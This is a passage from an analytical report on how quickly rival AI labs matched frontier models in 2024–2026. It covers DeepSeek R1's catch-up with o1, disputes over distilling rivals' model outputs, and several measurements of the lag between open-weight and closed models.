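These dates show when each company offered a reasoning model, but the models were not all as good as o1. When DeepSeek (2024) launched R1-Lite-Preview, it claimed only to match o1-preview on AIME and MATH. The newsletter article *Reasoning Revealed* gives AIME scores of 52.5 per cent for R1-Lite-Preview and 44.6 per cent for o1-preview, but R1-Lite-Preview beat o1-preview on only three of six benchmarks. Moonshot reported 77.5 per cent on AIME for Kimi k1.5, close to the full o1's score, on the same day that DeepSeek released R1.

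In October 2024, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University published its first report on trying to replicate o1. By late November it had fine-tuned an existing model on solutions distilled from o1, and the resulting model beat o1-preview on AIME. After DeepSeek published its method, a small group at Berkeley reproduced some of R1-Zero's behaviour on a number puzzle, using a model with 3 billion parameters and about $30 of computing.

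One reason so many groups could follow quickly is that reasoning training starts from an existing model. Alibaba, Google and Anthropic did not need to repeat the long and expensive first phase of training that competing with GPT-4 had required. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is little more than the previous Claude with reasoning training added.

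Anthropic may have had the method long before it released its product. Epoch AI mentions a rumour that the company reproduced reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement. The rumour is too weak to rely on, but it is plausible for a laboratory with a strong base model and earlier experiments of its own. If it is true, Anthropic spent most of its 165 days scaling up the method and preparing a product.

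### 130 days, 46 days and o3

R1 took 130 or 46 days to catch up with o1, depending on whether the count starts when OpenAI published the full o1's scores or when it released the model. OpenAI published the scores on 12 September 2024, 130 days before R1's release, and released the full o1 on 5 December, 46 days before R1.

The first figure is the better measure of catch-up time, because rivals knew in September what the full o1 could do. R1's 79.8 per cent on AIME was also higher than the 74.4 per cent OpenAI reported in September. The 46 days are relevant to customers, who had the full o1 for only that long before they could download a comparable model. They are a poor measure of how quickly DeepSeek worked, since it released R1-Lite-Preview two weeks before the full o1 came out.

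Neither figure includes the time when only OpenAI had the technique. Kowatek's *Inside OpenAI’s quest to make AI do anything for you* dates the internal breakthrough, known first as Q* and then as Strawberry, to 2023, at least eight months before the announcement and more than a year before R1. However, that breakthrough was an early result on mathematics problems, not a finished o1, and DeepSeek must also have had R1 for some time before releasing it.

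By any of these counts, R1 matched o1 quickly for an open-weight model. Open models took 16 months to match GPT-4, by Meta's own assessment. DeepSeek's release also gave rivals and the public a model equal to o1 on the same day, whereas they had gotten equals to GPT-3 more than a year apart.

But o1 was no longer OpenAI's best model when DeepSeek caught up with it. On 20 December, 31 days before R1's release, OpenAI had announced o3, which it said scored 96.7 per cent on AIME 2024. R1 got about six times as many problems wrong. OpenAI had trained o3 with ten times as much reasoning compute as o1, according to The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever*. The public could not use o3 until April 2025, so R1 was still close to the best model available when it was released.

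The o1 case gives mixed support to Hanson, who doubts that one project can keep a powerful discovery to itself for long. OpenAI tried to hide the details of o1, but others matched its published results in little more than four months. OpenAI still stayed ahead by using much more compute on the same technique, and its followers lacked the compute to keep up.

### Did DeepSeek find the method itself?

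DeepSeek did a good deal of the work behind R1 independently. It published GRPO in a paper on mathematical reasoning in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI announced o1. After R1's release, Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, wrote that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas that OpenAI had used on the way to o1. Chen's statement is unusually good evidence because he knew how o1 worked and had no obvious reason to give a competitor undeserved credit.

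Moonshot released Kimi k1.5 on the same day as R1, and had also trained it without a second network to predict rewards. Moonshot could not have copied this from the R1 paper, so more than one capable team could evidently develop the method.

Still, both companies had seen o1. DeepSeek's publications show that it had the algorithm early, but not when it began training models to produce very long reasoning. If it began after September 2024, R1 was a deliberate attempt to match a known result using DeepSeek's own tools. If it began earlier, o1 may only have led the company to put more resources into the project. R1-Lite-Preview came just 69 days after o1-preview, which suggests that some of the work was already under way.

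OpenAI also accused DeepSeek of taking a shortcut by distilling OpenAI's models. In January 2025 it told the Financial Times that it had proof, according to Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Says AI Industry Disruptor DeepSeek May Have Copied Its Work*. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" of distillation. Yann LeCun of Meta instead saw R1 as a success for open research, because DeepSeek had added new ideas to other people's published work. OpenAI repeated the accusation to American lawmakers a year later, in a memo described in Reuters' *OpenAI Suspects DeepSeek of Improving Models through Distillation* (2026).

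DeepSeek's researchers replied during Nature's peer review that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. Sun found the rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, a referee, could not be completely sure, but he thought other laboratories' replications showed that DeepSeek's recipe was good enough without OpenAI's outputs. Another referee, Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, said in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* that DeepSeek had "basically showed its hand", which let others verify and improve the method.

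The denial covers only reasoning examples. R1 also learned from about 200,000 other examples, some of them reused from DeepSeek-V3's fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues also acknowledged that the web pages used to train V3-Base contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. They said the text came from ordinary web crawling and that they had not deliberately added OpenAI's outputs in the final part of that training.

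Those web pages could have mattered to R1-Zero, because reinforcement learning can reward only solutions that the base model sometimes produces. DeepSeek thought V3-Base could produce plausible solutions partly because its training text contained so much written reasoning. Some of that reasoning probably came from OpenAI's models, but DeepSeek has not published the training data, so outsiders cannot tell how much.

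## Training on a rival's outputs, 2025–2026

DeepSeek denied that it had copied reasoning from OpenAI's models to build R1, but in 2026 American companies accused several leading Chinese laboratories of training on their models' answers, a practice called distillation. If the accusations are right, some of the fast catching-up since o1 depended on leading labs selling access to their models, and a lab that stopped selling access might have stayed ahead longer. How much longer depends on how much distillation helps, and estimates vary widely.

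### Answers and probabilities

In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, traces the term "distillation" to a 2015 paper by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean. In their original method, a student model learns to match the probability the teacher model gives to every possible next word, which is more exact than copying its answers. Companies that sell access to closed models do not show customers these probabilities, so a rival sees only the words the model chose.

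An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Both models have read "The cat sat on the", and only three next words are possible. Training changes the student's score for each word in proportion to the target probability minus the student's probability for that word.

| Next word | Teacher's probability | Student's probability | Change when the student sees all the probabilities | Change when it sees only "mat" |
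|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| sofa | 0.3 | 0.1 | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| floor | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |

In the last column the target is 1 for "mat" and 0 for the other words, so the student raises its probability for a word it already overrates. These errors cancel out over many samples, because the teacher writes "mat" 60 per cent of the time, "sofa" 30 per cent and "floor" 10 per cent, which makes the average change the same as with the full probabilities. A rival can therefore learn the same thing from text alone, but it needs many more examples.

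Followers select and rework the answers they collect. Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, gives an example. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described choosing about 5,000 answers from o1, translating them and assembling 10,750 examples in two languages to train one of Alibaba's models. They also warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

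A follower can also use the stronger model to remove errors from its training data, or to grade its own model's work during reinforcement learning. A strong model can grade tasks that a simple program cannot, such as rewriting a large piece of software in another programming language.

The most valuable outputs are the long chains of reasoning that companies now hide. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* explains that these chains can contain information missing from the final answer.

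### The models distilled from R1

DeepSeek had no need to withhold anything when it trained its own smaller models on R1's outputs. Epoch AI compares four of these models, all based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The table shows each model's percentage of correct answers and the number of parameters it uses for each token.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
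| Distilled, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Distilled, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Distilled, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Distilled, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The smallest student model solved three times as many AIME problems as GPT-4o. The 2023 imitations of ChatGPT had mostly picked up its style. The student models probably did better because they learned from long written reasoning instead of ordinary chat answers.

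But none of the students matched R1 on any of the tests, and the smaller ones fell far behind. The smallest still got 84 per cent on MATH, which makes it look close to R1, but only 34 per cent on GPQA, where random guessing among the four options would score about 25. Even the 32-billion-parameter student, which does nearly as much computation per token as R1, scored nine points lower than R1 on GPQA. R1 has far more parameters in total, which gives it more room to store facts.

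Epoch AI also estimated that, without distillation, a developer would have needed several times as much compute in the initial phase of training to match the students' scores on GPQA, and hundreds of times as much or more to match their scores on MATH. The large difference between these estimates suggests that neither reliably shows how much compute distillation saves in general.

Broader comparisons also give imperfect estimates of how much distillation saves. The Allen Institute's Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper limit on the saving. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models it distilled them from. People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 per cent of the time, although the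 mini models do worse on tests of factual knowledge. OpenAI can train its mini models on the larger models' full probabilities and unedited reasoning, so a rival without these would probably save less.

From this evidence, Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the compute a follower needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold. Tenfold matters because Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu, combined. If distillation cuts the compute needed by a factor of three, a tenfold disadvantage shrinks to a little over threefold.

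### The accusations of 2026

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of violating its terms of service by collecting Claude's answers on an industrial scale to train their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the number of exchanges it attributes to each company. The token counts in the table are those numbers multiplied by Lambert's rough assumption of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange.

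| Company | Exchanges alleged | Approximate tokens | Main skills targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 1.5–3.8 billion | Reasoning, grading answers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | 34–85 billion | Using software tools, programming, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 130–325 billion | Programming, using software tools |

MiniMax was still collecting answers when Anthropic detected it. Anthropic then released a new model, and within 24 hours MiniMax had switched nearly half its requests to that model.

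Lambert thought that MiniMax's and Moonshot's data could meaningfully improve a model, but that DeepSeek's would have a negligible effect. The volume of DeepSeek's data alone doesn't support that judgement, because Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1 into another model, only slightly more than the upper estimate for DeepSeek. Lambert also thought the exchanges looked like minor experiments by a small team, which is a better reason.

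Anthropic also claimed that the Chinese laboratories' rapid advances "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". Its evidence shows what the laboratories collected, but not how much their models improved as a result. Anthropic competes with these laboratories and supports export controls on chips, and it used the claim to argue that the controls work better than they seem to.

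Anthropic later attributed 28.8 million exchanges to Alibaba, the most of any company (Stan 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). By October, it had reported campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories (IBTimes UK, *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*). Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation. Anthropic also claimed that Zhipu, also called Z.ai, had tried to distil Claude while developing its GLM-5.3 model, and Zhipu did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the claim (The Straits Times, *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*).

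The American government accepted the companies' account. A White House memorandum of April 2026 described deliberate, industrial-scale distillation campaigns based mainly in China, and a House committee unanimously approved a bill to identify and punish those responsible. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to sanction Chinese firms whose distillation amounted to intellectual property theft. That month, Chinese officials told their American counterparts that distillation was a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against genuine theft but made no firm commitments, according to a US official quoted by Khaleej Times.

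Distillation itself is not illegal, and American companies use it too. The South China Morning Post reported that one of them, Thinking Machines, used other developers' models, including one of Moonshot's, to generate early training data for its Inkling model (Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026)). The dispute is mainly about scale and permission, since OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the training of competing models on their outputs.

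### How much it helps

An American official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying that better engineering, algorithms, data and model design had also contributed.

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, makes the most detailed case for a large effect. It argues that skilled companies in a competitive market would not put so much effort into distillation if it did not help them. That is a good reason to think the companies benefit, but even a modest benefit could justify the effort, because collecting answers costs little compared with building a large computing cluster. CNAS also points out that China has a less developed industry for supplying expert-written training data, so its laboratories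 may depend on American models instead. But they may just prefer the cheaper source, and if they lost it, they could pay Chinese experts to write examples, as American laboratories pay theirs.

Lambert takes a more moderate view in Interconnects. He thinks distillation can help a laboratory catch up much faster in a particular skill, especially if it has not yet built its own training for that skill. He describes it as a way for laboratories that cannot get enough chips to gain extra compute. But he doubts that it is crucial to Chinese models' abilities. Researchers have often found that a stronger teacher model's answers unexpectedly make a student model worse, so using them well is a research problem. Wildeford and Bearman, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, favour sanctions against the companies responsible but call the size of the effect "unclear and disputed".

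Those who think distillation is oversold point to reinforcement learning, which now produces many of the largest gains. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts, and another model's answers cannot replace them. The follower still has to build the training problems and pay for the computation. On this view, distilled examples mainly give the model a better starting point, and R1-Zero came close to R1 in mathematics without one.

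A better starting point can still matter a good deal. CNAS argues that distillation lets a model solve more problems at the start of reinforcement learning and so learn from harder ones. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how hard it is to get a good starting point without distillation. For school mathematics, it was evidently not very hard. A teacher's examples probably help more with long programming tasks, which may require hundreds of correct steps and which an untrained model may almost never finish. Programming and the use of software tools were also the main skills that Moonshot and MiniMax allegedly sought from Claude.

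ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, offers a rare comparison because its founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly banned researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023, and Anthropic has not accused it of doing so. Stan notes that several smaller Chinese companies that Anthropic did accuse have since overtaken ByteDance. Some employees see the ban as one reason the company lags, according to a report by The Information that udn's *AI競爭白熱化！張一鳴喊「拒絕蒸餾」* summarises.

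We would expect this if distillation were very valuable, but the comparison is with only one company. ByteDance also differs from its Chinese rivals in keeping nearly all its models closed, and engineers at a company that is behind may find it easier to blame a rule than their own work. At most, the case suggests that distillation has helped some laboratories overtake a domestic competitor.

### What happens when access tightens

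The most direct test would be to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS considers this impractical because outsiders have neither the original model nor the data, and a full-scale run would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Benchmark scores are also inconclusive. Chinese models do relatively well on programming and science and worse on abstract puzzles, perhaps because programming and science are easier to distil or because developers chose to concentrate on useful skills.

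A cheaper test became possible in October 2026, when Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new safeguards had cut the data distillers collected from Claude by around 90 to 99 per cent. The safeguards restrict access to Claude's reasoning, detect and block attempts to extract it, and ban repeat offenders. OpenAI also strengthened its protections. In its own tests, simulated attackers recovered hidden reasoning 54 per cent of the time from GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent of the time from the better-protected GPT-6.2 Astra.

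If every leading company closed off this data, the size of the resulting lag would help show which of the competing views is right. Growth rates from earlier periods give a rough estimate of that lag. With training compute growing fourfold a year and methods improving at the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, effective compute rises about elevenfold a year. Losing a threefold saving in compute would set a follower back by about five months, and losing a fivefold saving by about eight. If distillation is oversold, the delay should be much shorter, but if Chinese progress depends on it, the gap should keep widening as new American models come out.

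Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives an estimate that Chinese models' lag could grow from between three and six months to about nine months. But the United States tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies during the same period, and Zhipu reportedly delayed releases because it had access to fewer chips. Reduced access to chips could therefore also explain a longer lag.

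The Indian Express' *DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra to train latest models* summarises a report by The Information that the two Chinese laboratories relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra's outputs for models they released in October. IBTimes UK adds that Anthropic's restrictions on Claude had reportedly pushed them towards OpenAI, though nobody has published technical evidence for these claims. If the report is true, the laboratories were still training on a rival's outputs after Anthropic's safeguards took effect, so models released that autumn are not evidence of what happens without such data.

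Comparing ByteDance with the laboratories that Anthropic accused could help separate the two causes. Limits on chips should affect all Chinese laboratories, while limits on distillation should affect only those that practise it. If the accused laboratories lose ground to ByteDance over the next year, distillation was probably important to them. If ByteDance slows down with them, chips are the more likely cause. The comparison would be rough because ByteDance may have a different supply of chips, but it requires no access to secret training data.

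### Overtaking and withholding

Distillation is much better suited to catching up than to overtaking. Epoch AI thinks a laboratory with little compute might keep up in three ways: through its own innovations, by copying others' methods or by using their models. Only the first gives it a real chance of moving ahead. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a similar argument from Zhang Yiming, whom the Chinese outlet LatePost paraphrased as saying that distilling Claude could at best keep closing the gap and would hardly lead to surpassing Claude.

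A student can still become better than the model it learned from. According to Interconnects, Anthropic's Sonnet model was for a time better than the larger Opus, partly because Anthropic had distilled Opus into it so well. But a rival that did the same would have passed only the model it learned from, and the leader would probably have a newer one by then. The larger benefit to a follower may be that it needs less compute to catch up and can use more for its own research, which might produce the next advance.

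A leader can make distillation much harder by withholding its model, but this costs money. Anthropic acknowledged that its safeguards had made it turn away significant revenue, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. Lambert doubts that any leading laboratory will stop selling other developers access to its models. A company could instead reserve its best model for itself or a few trusted customers and keep selling an older one. Followers would then learn from a model the leader had already improved on.

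Withholding also works only until one capable follower releases an open-weight model. Other developers can then distil from that model instead, and because they have its weights, they can see its full output probabilities.

A company attempting a local takeoff would have a strong reason to withhold its best system. Competitors of Hanson's secretive UberTool would have had no outputs to train on. The catch-up times of 2025 and 2026, which come from leaders that sold access to their models, probably understate how long rivals would need to match a company that did not. By the rough calculation above, the difference might be five to eight months, plus the time rivals would lose by not knowing the advance was possible.

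## How far ahead the leaders were in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 and 2026, open-weight models usually matched the best closed models after two to six months, or after eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. R1's delay of 130 days was therefore typical, although on many tests open models have not been as close to the frontier since. The leading closed laboratories were much closer to one another, and most leaders lost first place within about two months. These figures cover only released models, not whatever the laboratories were keeping to themselves.

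### Measurements of the open-weight lag

Using its Capabilities Index, Epoch AI found in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were an average of three months behind the frontier. In May 2026, it put their average lag since January at four months. It also found, using the same index, that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. The Chinese average is longer partly because it includes 2023 and 2024, when Meta rather than a Chinese company made many of the best open models.

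Other estimates of the lead use different measures. The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks in its Intelligence Index. For each record-setting open model, yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* looks up the earliest closed model with the same index score. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from METR, a research non-profit that measures the length of tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counts the days open models took to reach earlier frontier scores, and finds that it was mostly two to six months.

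| Source | What it compares | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models | To October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months |
| yaroslavvb | Best open model and its closed equal | June 2026 | 3.4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of task completed | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
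| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and the closed frontier | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |

These results agree fairly well, but each is less precise than it looks. Epoch AI's rise from three months to four could easily come from the method. The average gap in 2026 was eight points, which Epoch AI compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released them eight and a half months apart, which would make the lag about twice as long as four months. Revisions to the index also change the measured gaps. In October 2025 Epoch AI described o3 and GPT-5 as about seven points apart, but in its table from the following May they are less than three points apart.

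Mozilla estimated the lead by fitting two growth curves. In its fit, the length of task that closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months, so a lead of 4.4 months means that they can complete tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open models can. For open models, the doubling time is 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open models would gain 1/3.9 − 1/5.5, or about 0.075, doublings a month on closed models and close the gap of 0.8 doublings in about 11 months. They would then overtake closed models, which is hard to believe because the developers of open models learn so much from the leaders. The lag may be about right, but the growth rates are a poor basis for a forecast. Mozilla also campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

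### How to time one threshold

A spring 2026 comparison uses 17 benchmarks rather than a single index. It sets thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and measures the time from when the first closed model passes a threshold to when the first open model does.

OpenAI's o1-preview passed 70 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, on 12 September 2024, with a score of 73.3 per cent. R1 was the first open-weight model to pass that threshold, with 71.5 per cent on 20 January 2025. The lag was therefore 130 days, or 4.3 months. If the same two models were first at several thresholds on one benchmark, the pair would count only once.

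The comparison dates this gap to January 2025, when R1 equaled the closed model's result. This backward-looking gap is the age of a closed model's result when an open model equals it. Most people would rather know the forward-looking gap, which is how long open models will take to equal today's best closed model, but nobody can measure that until it happens.

The average includes only lags that have ended, so if the lag is growing, the average will show the growth late. In Epoch AI's table of May 2026, two closed models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, had passed 155 points on 5 February, while the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, had 151.6. Almost four months had passed without an open-weight model reaching 155 points, but the average could not yet include that lag.

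This method also gives a longer lag than Epoch AI's own average when applied to the same table. GPT-5 reached 150 points on 7 August 2025. Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.1 came within a tenth of a point of that on 7 April 2026, and Kimi K2.6 passed it on 20 April, 256 days after GPT-5. This is only one threshold, and the margins of error on all three scores are several points wide, but it is another reason to treat the four-month figure as approximate.

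### Why private tests show a larger gap

The comparison of 17 benchmarks produced about 110 measurements. In spring 2026, open models were four to six months behind on the nine benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months behind on the eight with private questions. In both groups, the gap was smallest around the release of R1 and had grown since.

The most likely explanation is that public test questions affect training. A developer may fail to remove them from the web pages it collects, or may write similar practice problems and keep adjusting the model until its score rises. All developers have some reason to do this, but a company with few large customers depends more on benchmark scores for publicity. Closed laboratories also have more business customers who can tell them where a model fails at real work. If this is right, the gap in real work could be even wider than the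 gap on private tests.

The private tests may exaggerate the size of the lead, however. To keep the questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through an outside company instead of the developer's own service, and small faults in that company's setup can lower the score. OpenAI had access to some of the questions in FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, which may have raised its models' scores and caused some lags to be measured from too early a date. All three benchmarks of general reasoning were also private, so open models may have done worse on private tests because they are weaker at reasoning rather than because the questions were secret.

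Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot announced in October 2026, shows how uneven an open model's performance can be. The table gives some of the scores, in per cent, that Moonshot published for it and three leading closed models, as reported in IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*.

| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
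| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (computer tasks by typed command) | 65.7 | 57.9 | 58.2 | 66.4 |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 75.5 | 67.4 | 74.1 | 74.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | 94.2 | 93.7 | 96.1 | 93.9 |
| Program Bench | 31.5 | 53.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 38.1 | 40.0 | 68.1 | 63.3 |
| HLE-Diamond (very hard expert questions) | 39.4 | 55.1 | 65.8 | 60.9 |

The gap had not closed, although it looks closed in the first three rows. K3.1 Pro was 26 points behind GPT-6 Astra on HLE-Diamond. It was less than two points behind on GPQA Diamond because every model scored near the maximum.

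Kimi 3.1 Pro also ranked lower in real use than on combined benchmarks. Le Fil IA's *Kimi 3.1 Pro (104B actifs, 2,8T au total)* (2026) reports that it was fourth on the Artificial Analysis index but thirteenth on Agent Arena, which scores models on more than 17,500 long tasks from real users, using signs such as complaints and failed commands. Similarly, its predecessor, Kimi K3, was third on SWE-bench Verified but tenth on the more practical Vals Index, according to a RedMonk analysis summarised in @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026). Ranks exaggerate small differences, since one company may have several models in a row, but both cases are consistent with the results on private benchmarks.

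In November 2026 Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index so that laboratories can't train on most of the test, as PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reported. Lags measured on the new version should be more reliable, but they will be hard to compare with earlier ones.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, put the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months. Some of that lag may now be deliberate, because Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from K3.1 Pro's training to make misuse harder. On one of Moonshot's own tests, the released model solved 81 per cent of the problems, compared with 90.5 per cent for an unrestricted version (Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

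### Whether R1 was the low point

Mozilla's July 2026 report, as described in Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*, also shows that open models were closest to closed ones just after R1. Closed models led by 8.04 percentage points in January 2024, 0.5 in August 2024 and almost nothing in February 2025. By mid-2026, their lead had grown again to 3.3 points.

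The figures from yaroslavvb contradict this. They show the lag peaking at 9.8 months in December 2024, when DeepSeek-V3 equalled Claude 3 Opus, and then falling. The shortest recorded lag was 2.2 months, when DeepSeek V4 Pro equalled Claude Sonnet 4.6 in April 2026.

The disagreement comes partly from using different units. A lead in percentage points shrinks when a test becomes too easy for everyone, even if the follower is still months behind. That may be why Mozilla has open models almost level in August 2024, four months before yaroslavvb's peak. A lag measured in months grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, and then drops suddenly. DeepSeek-V3 and R1 came out less than four weeks apart, and in that time the lag fell from nearly ten months to little more than four. An average for "early 2025" therefore depends heavily on its start date.

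One set of benchmarks probably can't cover the whole period, either. Cloutier and colleagues argue that each era needs its own tests because what people use models for keeps changing. They rate Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM 5.3 as more useful in practice than R1 was in its day. R1 was nearly level with o1 on exam problems, and in early 2025 few people used any model for hours of unsupervised programming. A model released in 2026 has to keep up with the leaders on that kind of programming too.

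R1 probably marked the narrowest gap between open models and the frontier across different kinds of tests, because no later open model has been so close on both public and private ones. But its lag of 4.3 months is near the middle of the range for 2025 and 2026, and several later models were faster on the public indexes.

### Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro

The fastest recent catch-up came from Moonshot, which released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Hindustan Times' *America’s AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* described K3 as only slightly less capable than Fable and Sol, the latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. K3 scored about the same on the Artificial Analysis index as GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released 84 days earlier. Moonshot then trained K3 further to make K3.1 Pro, which overtook GPT-6 Astra on the index, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*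 (Franzen, 2026).

How far behind K3.1 Pro was depends on the dates chosen. It scored 55, and Moonshot began selling access to it on 23 October. Claude Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, scored 53, and Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, scored 58.

| Counting from | Counting to | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, the first closed model to score at least 55 | Moonshot's launch, 23 October | 31 |
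| Fable 5.1, a former leader that K3.1 Pro had passed | Moonshot's launch, 23 October | 52 |
| Fable 5.1 | Release of the weights, 4 November | 64 |
| Fable 5.1 | Raschka's article, 3 December | 93 |

Le Fil IA reported in its headline that the gap had shrunk to one month, which fits the first row. Raschka gives 93 days for the same model, which fits the last. Both are defensible, since the one-month figure measures how quickly Moonshot reached a score and the 93-day figure measures how out of date the best open model was on a particular day. Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind on that day.

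For most people who download K3.1 Pro, the practical lag is longer than any of these. Even at four bits each, its weights take up about 1.4 terabytes, far more than an ordinary graphics card can hold. Tom's Hardware reports from Mozilla's data that in September the best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top of the Artificial Analysis index, and the best that fits on a single graphics processor scored 23 points below. Most users of the largest open models will rent them from a company with the right machines, much as they would rent a closed model, but they can choose among several companies, and the developer can't withdraw the model later.

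### Rivalry among the closed laboratories

The closed laboratories follow one another so closely that their leads are better measured in weeks than in months. Between GPT-4's loss of first place on the ECI and June 2026, the median leader held first place for only about seven weeks. The table shows six consecutive leaders, using scores from Epoch AI's May 2026 table.

| Date | Model | Developer | ECI | Days in first place |
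|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 153.5 | 23 |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 154.2 | 56 |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 155.9 | 14 |
| 19 February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 156.6 | 14 |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 157.7 | 49 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 159.4 | still first in May |

Each new leader beat the last by less than two points, but every score is uncertain by at least two points either way, so some of these changes of leader may not be real. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 came out on the same day as GPT-5.3 Codex and scored only 0.6 points lower. At the end of April, the best models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta were within about four points of one another. The best open-weight model was another three and a half points below Meta's.

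The leaders were still close in late November. Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first, but only at its most expensive setting. One setting lower, the leading models were tied at 62, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

Combined scores could hide a large lead in one important skill, and in April 2026 Anthropic seemed to have such a lead. Its Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a computer network. Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to the model. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to paying developers on 23 April, and within weeks of Mythos Preview's result AISI found that GPT-5.5 could also finish the attack.

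OpenAI can't have built GPT-5.5 in response to that result, because training and testing such a model takes months. The two companies had been developing similar abilities in parallel, so the case provides little evidence about how hard Mythos Preview would be to copy. AISI's test also can't show which of two models is better once both reach the last step. Still, the case shows the limits of holding back a model for safety, since Anthropic could control who used Mythos Preview but not when a competitor would sell a model with the same ability.

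### Reasons to expect a wider gap

The strongest reason is compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-5, a figure it labels speculative, and that Moonshot used about an eleventh as much, 5.8 × 10²⁴, for Kimi K2.5. K2.5 came out 173 days after GPT-5 and scored 148.2, just under two points lower.

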